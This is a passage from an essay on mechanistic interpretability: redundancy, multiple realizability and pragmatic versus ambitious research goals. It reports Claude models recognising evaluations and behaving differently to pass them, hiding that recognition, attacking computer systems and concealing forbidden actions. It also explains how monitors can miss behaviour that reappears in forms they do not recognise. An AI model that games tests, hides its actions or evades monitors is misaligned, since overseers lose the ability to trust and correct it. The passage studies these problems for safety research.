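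Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which means reporting its uncertainty and testing it against alternatives. In our example, each analyst could run the search 20 times from different starting points and report every pair it returned. The chance of missing any of the three pairs would be about 3 × (2/3)²⁰, or less than 0.1 per cent, so the two analysts would almost certainly report the same list. Mahale's proposed standard for legal evidence therefore looks more attainable, if regulators accept a list as an answer.

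Agreement between analysts isn't enough, though, because two analysts who use the same flawed method may agree on an artefact. Several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Running the same analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the model would help to detect such artefacts.

### Useful explanations and true ones

If safety work doesn't require a unique mechanism, researchers might stop looking for one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) consider this option in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, after finding many incompatible explanations of the same small networks. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control what a network does. But Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that some people may consider uniqueness essential, for example because they don't feel they understand a network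 that has several conflicting explanations. In that case, researchers would need stricter criteria than they use now.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but both can be true if the network is redundant and runs the algorithm in both places. In our example, components 1 and 2 can produce the behaviour, and so can components 3 and 4. These explanations conflict only if one adds that nothing else can produce it. It is harder to accept both explanations when they attribute different algorithms to the same components.

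Experience also supports pragmatism. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. One obstacle it lists is self-repair, which prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions. The team now judges research by its results on "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for a safety goal.

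Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. They got this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that a very incomplete understanding of the model was enough.

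Subtracting the direction was enough to show that the figure of 0 per cent was wrong. Whether 8 per cent is right depends partly on whether Sonnet 4.5 had a second way of recognising tests. If it did, it may still have recognised some of them after the subtraction, and the true rate could be higher. The true rate could also be lower if the intervention itself caused some of the bad behaviour, a difficulty that the team mentions. Someone who cares only about prediction and control therefore still needs to know whether there is another sufficient set.

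#### Explanations that match the model's own steps

Others want more than useful predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's learned internal structure already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers should try to extract. They call the ideal version the ur-explanation, and argue that it is unique. An explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* over a set of inputs to the extent that, at every layer i,

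sᵢ ≈ xᵢ

where sᵢ is the activation that the explanation predicts and xᵢ is the model's actual activation. Matching the model's outputs is not enough if the steps in between differ.

A model can have one true explanation even if it has three mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. If a request activates all six components, an explanation that includes only components 1 and 2 leaves out most of the relevant activity, while one that includes all three pairs matches it.

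But the definition can accept an explanation that misses dormant backups. Suppose the other two pairs stay off on every input in the set and turn on only if component 1 or 2 fails. An explanation that treats them as permanently inactive matches every activation, but a developer relying on it would wrongly expect deleting component 1 to stop the behaviour. To rule this out, explanatory faithfulness would have to cover activations under interventions, as causal abstraction does.

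Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives some support to the idea that networks have their own structure to find. Cammarata thinks the common belief that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts is mostly a misreading of early evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90 per cent had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. If that holds up, researchers could study the network's own neurons and make fewer arbitrary choices about what counts as a component. The network could still have redundancy, since two neurons with clear jobs can have the same job.

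Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network, and suggest that several divisions may be acceptable, depending on their use. Sparse autoencoders, for example, may represent a concept as one feature or split it into several narrower ones, depending on the experimenter's settings. Researchers often treat this as a failure to find the true features. Accepting several divisions removes some disputes about grain, but it doesn't affect the number of removals needed to stop a behaviour. A developer can describe the pairs as six neurons or as three larger units, and will still have to break all three pairs.

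#### The practical case for complete understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the field's original goal on practical grounds. The post, a personal view from a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, compares partial methods to print statements added to a faulty program. Each gives a little information, and together they can mislead, whereas with a debugger the programmer can see at once which assumptions were wrong. Understanding why a safety method works should also help researchers predict whether it will work on future models.

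The author's team trains new models with very few connections. The resulting circuits need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as indirect object identification. The GPT-2 circuit for that task has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each. The team also uses a somewhat stricter test of faithfulness, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text instead of over the task. Small circuits make it easier to search for other circuits that explain the same behaviour, but they don't guarantee that none exist. In small perceptrons, training for sparsity was only weakly associated with uniqueness.

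The author concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available measures. A reader commenting on the post objects that self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make it hard in practice to give even a robust informal argument that an explanation is complete. Such an argument has to exclude hidden structure anywhere in the network. Ambitious and pragmatic researchers both face this difficulty when they want to remove a behaviour, because they have to prove that there are no further sufficient sets.

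### Whether redundancy defeats the causal approach

Some AI safety researchers argue that multiple realizability limits the whole causal-mechanistic approach, in which researchers divide a model into causal components and work out how these produce its behaviour. The approach is meant to let us predict and control what a model does, but what we learn about one realizer of a behaviour may not apply when the model uses another. Models can produce the same harmful behaviour with activations that monitors don't recognise, and Chinchilla recovered much of its performance after losing a layer. Larger models have more room for alternative realizers, so these researchers expect the problem to grow.

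The best reply is that causal methods can study several realizers as well as one. Researchers discovered the compensation in Chinchilla by intervening on its layers, and conditional co-ablation finds backups that don't show up in ordinary runs. The claim that any of three pairs can produce a behaviour is a causal model, and it correctly predicts which deletions will stop the behaviour. Different realizers may also share a later step. In some models, for example, the harm detectors seem to share a refusal signal, and intervening on that signal works whichever detector is active.

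The argument succeeds only if the list of realizers is too long or too changeable to write down, as Fodor believed about the physical states that can realize pain. The evidence is mixed. In each of five models with GPT-2's architecture, exactly one pair of attention heads could induce the answer to a simple task. In Llama-7B, however, the neurons that made up for a missing head differed from prompt to prompt.

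The reply is weakest when something favours the realizers that developers don't know about. If someone is trying to defeat a monitor, or if training rewards a model for satisfying one, the behaviour is likely to reappear in a form that the monitor misses. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of ordinary occurrences may catch very few under these conditions. This seriously limits monitoring and removal, but causal analysis can still be useful for other purposes, such as explaining what happened in a particular run.

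### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move away from complete explanations. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team previously tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

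Part of the reason is that safety work needs interpretability sooner than expected. Developers monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning, which may become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so the team wants monitors that inspect activations directly.

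One way to inspect activations is to translate them into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents given these descriptions also did better than agents without them on a benchmark that requires working out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

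A description of this kind doesn't depend on which components produced the activation. If two sets of heads write the same signal to the residual stream, the description should be the same for both, so upstream redundancy isn't a problem. The method could still miss a mechanism that doesn't affect the activations it describes. Its training also rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

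The team also investigates incidents in which Claude models have misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, or on which features of the situation influenced its decision. They concern actual causes, so an investigator has to identify the mechanism that acted on that occasion and can ignore any inactive backup. A developer trying to prevent the next incident also has to consider the backup, since it might act next time.
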